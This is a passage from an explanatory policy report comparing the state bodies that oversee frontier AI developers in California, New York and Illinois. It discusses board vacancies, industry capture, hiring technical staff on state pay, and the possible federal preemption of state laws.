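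The urn task resembles the judgement the Board would have made each year about whether the evidence had shifted enough to justify a new threshold. The result suggests that nine informed members could have improved on GovOps's judgement without much delay. But unlike students in an experiment, who turn up and have no employer or patron, the Board's members would have depended on whoever appointed them.

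Vacancies can stop a board from acting. From January 2017 until March 2022, the federal Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from government employees, had too few members to decide cases. Similar vacancies on the Board of Frontier Models would have blocked GovOps's new thresholds and audit rules.

Agencies with a single head avoid this problem, because an acting head can sign a regulation. DFS had an acting superintendent when Hochul announced the RAISE Act agreement, and it kept operating. But policy can change as soon as the governor replaces the head. Supporters of boards usually argue that fixed and staggered terms prevent such sudden changes. SB 1047 provided for neither, so the Board would have had the delays of a commission without much of its protection from politics.

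### Industry money and capture

An industry captures a regulator when the regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. The economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this usually happens because a few companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Frontier AI fits this description closely, because these laws apply to a handful of very rich companies and the public cannot read the incident reports.

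DIGIT is the only one of the three bodies funded by developers, so it looks the most exposed to their influence. Research on banking gives some support to this worry. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) found signs that American banks that paid higher fees were supervised more leniently. Some banks can also choose their regulator by changing their charter, which gives the regulator a reason to keep them happy.

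That mechanism should be weak in New York. A developer cannot choose another regulator and still operate in the state. If one left, DFS would divide the same costs among the others, so DIGIT would lose no income. A developer also cannot lower its bill by persuading DIGIT to treat it leniently. However, all the payers would gain from a smaller office and could press the Governor and the superintendent for one. The act has no spending cap or fixed yearly budget. Adding either would reassure the companies but make that pressure easier to apply.

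Cal OES takes no money from developers, but it could still be lenient with them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared state and federal examiners who took turns supervising the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers linked the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to thinner resources. They found no sign that examiners were hoping for jobs in banking.

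California has more reason than New York to worry about its local economy, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. But Cal OES has few chances to be lenient, because it imposes no penalties. The Attorney General decides whether to act, and Bonta sued OpenAI in the law's first year. This is only one case, but it shows that an elected official can gain from confronting a local industry.

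In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow argued that protection from dismissal is only one defence against capture. Others include the source of an agency's money, limits on its staff's ties to industry, and its ability to publish information that wins public support. Each of the three bodies lacks at least one of these defences. The Board had a strict rule against financial interests but no money of its own and no information to publish. DIGIT has its own money and will publish reports, but the RAISE Act sets no rule on its staff's past or future employers, leaving this to New York's general ethics law. Cal OES will also publish reports but has no money of its own.

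### Hiring technical staff on state pay

Governments tend to pay highly educated workers less than private companies do. In *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees* (2017), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that federal workers with a doctorate or professional degree earned about a quarter less than similar workers in private companies, while those with no more than a high school education earned about a third more. These figures cover federal workers in all occupations, and the gap for specialists in frontier AI is probably much wider.

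More money alone does not solve this. Suppose DIGIT spent half of the reported $10.4 million on IT and the rest on staff who cost $260,000 each, including benefits. It could employ twenty people, a respectable team for a law that covers a handful of companies. But leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that amount, and charging developers an assessment does not change the state's salary scales. Congress addressed funding and pay separately for federal bank regulators, which charge the banks they supervise and may also set their own pay. New York's legislators let DIGIT charge developers but did not let it set its own pay.

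SB 1047 sought experts for a board instead of full-time staff. An academic can advise on thresholds without leaving a university, so salary matters less. This approach would probably have worked for the two academic seats and the weapons expert, but it would have worked less well for the industry seat because of the bill's ban on financial interests.

Cal OES has the hardest task because it has no seats reserved for experts, no dedicated money and little other work that would attract a specialist in AI models. It can borrow staff from other parts of the state government, but the statute does not require any office to lend them.

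DIGIT can get round the pay problem through the research centre at Binghamton, because university researchers can help it without leaving academia. If confidentiality stops DIGIT from showing them a report like our invented company's, it could appoint a few of them as part-time staff so they could read such reports as officials.

### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 gives oversight of frontier AI to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, together with the Attorney General. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The choice of agency resembles California's, but the funding and registration rules resemble New York's, because large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a pro rata share of the agency's costs.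 Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company must report a critical safety incident to both the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, and both must review it. The Attorney General, who can sue, therefore hears at the same time as the agency, which neither California nor New York guarantees. If our invented company had also used its model in Illinois, it would have owed two more reports by 9:00 on Thursday. The act's yearly audits start in 2028, so private experts paid by the developers will make some of the technical judgements. The agency's first yearly report is due by 1 January 2029.

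### What federal action would leave to the states

By early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced any of these laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up the task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the Commission has the authority to override these laws. Until a court or Congress acts, Cal OES and DIGIT can continue their work as before.

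The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could keep or adopt stronger rules, and federal law would override only weaker ones. She had not released the full text.

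| Body | Under the July bill | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Keeps receiving reports if "new" spares existing laws; otherwise loses most of its role under SB 53 | Keeps its 15-day system unless the federal rule is stricter |
| DIGIT | Could probably still register and charge developers, but not add reporting duties | Keeps its 72-hour rule unless the federal rule is stricter, and can add duties that go further |
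| A revived Board of Frontier Models | Could not approve new binding duties on audits | Could approve audit rules stricter than the federal ones |

The effect of the July version of the bill depends on what "new" means. If it means obligations that a state creates after Congress acts, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive, but a later DIGIT regulation requiring companies to report thefts of model weights would not. New York would then lose its power to add such requirements, the power that most distinguishes its office from California's. The bill would leave in place laws that apply to everyone, so Bonta could still use the Unfair Competition Law against a frontier developer.

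The ban might also be temporary. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in what appears to be the same bill, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A ban of that length would cover the period in which an office such as DIGIT would otherwise write its first rules.

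The federal floor has better prospects than it did in the summer. Democrats will control both houses from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. But Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto on their own. A floor would also require someone to decide which of two laws is more protective. New York requires a report sooner than California but, unlike California, does not protect whistleblowers. If a federal law required reports within 48 hours but defined incidents more narrowly than the states do, a court could reasonably find it stricter on one point and weaker on the other.
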